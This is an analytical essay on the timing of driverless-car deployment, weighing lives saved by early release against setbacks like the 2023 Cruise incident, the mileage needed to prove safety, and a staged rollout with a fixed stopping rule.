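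The benefit of early release depends heavily on whether it speeds up improvement and adoption, as a rough calculation shows. About 39,000 people died on US roads in 2024. If self-driving cars did a tenth of the driving and were 10% safer, they would save about 390 lives a year. Waiting five years to release them would mean about 2,000 more deaths. Cars that were 75% safer would save about 2,950 lives a year, so if early release made them available one year sooner, it would save roughly 2,600 more lives.

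Early release could also delay the much safer cars. In October 2023 a Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. California suspended the company's driverless permits, and General Motors abandoned the robotaxi business the following year. If a similar failure delayed the much safer cars by one year, the delay would lead to more deaths than the slightly safer cars had prevented in five years.

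More basically, nobody can tell before release whether a fleet is 10% safer. By RAND's own 2016 formula, showing a 10% reduction in deaths with 80% power takes about 51 billion miles, and showing a 10% reduction in injuries takes over 700 million. A regulator that adopted the 10% threshold would have to rely on the developer's safety case to tell cars slightly safer than human drivers from cars slightly worse. A fleet that did a tenth of American driving would cover 51 billion miles in about two months, but a fleet that large would already be in wide use.

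The argument for early release is stronger when the likely improvement is large. Suppose a safety case justifies 90% confidence that the cars have 80% fewer crashes than human drivers, but leaves a 10% chance that they have twice as many. The expected crash rate is then $0.9\times0.2+0.1\times2=0.38$ times the human rate, so replacing human miles with driverless ones would probably prevent crashes even before anyone had proved the cars safer. If there were instead a 10% chance that the cars crashed more than 8.2 times as often as human drivers, the expected rate would be higher than the human rate. The decision therefore depends on how dangerous the cars could be if the safety case is wrong, and how quickly someone would stop them.

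Averages also leave out who takes the risk. Unlike passengers, pedestrians and other drivers do not choose to share the road with an unproven car. That is a good reason to demand more than a bare expected benefit and to keep the first stage small. It is a weaker reason to wait for proof about deaths, because human drivers would keep putting the same people at risk in the meantime.

A new company that had to wait for fatality statistics could never start. California's 50,000 driverless miles, however, are too few to reliably reveal even an injury rate five times that of human drivers. A limited stage of a few million miles, with independent review of the safety case and a stopping rule fixed in advance, would be a better test than either. If the cars had 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, they would probably have one or two in the first 1.7 million miles, compared with about six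 for human drivers. That difference would usually be enough to show an improvement.
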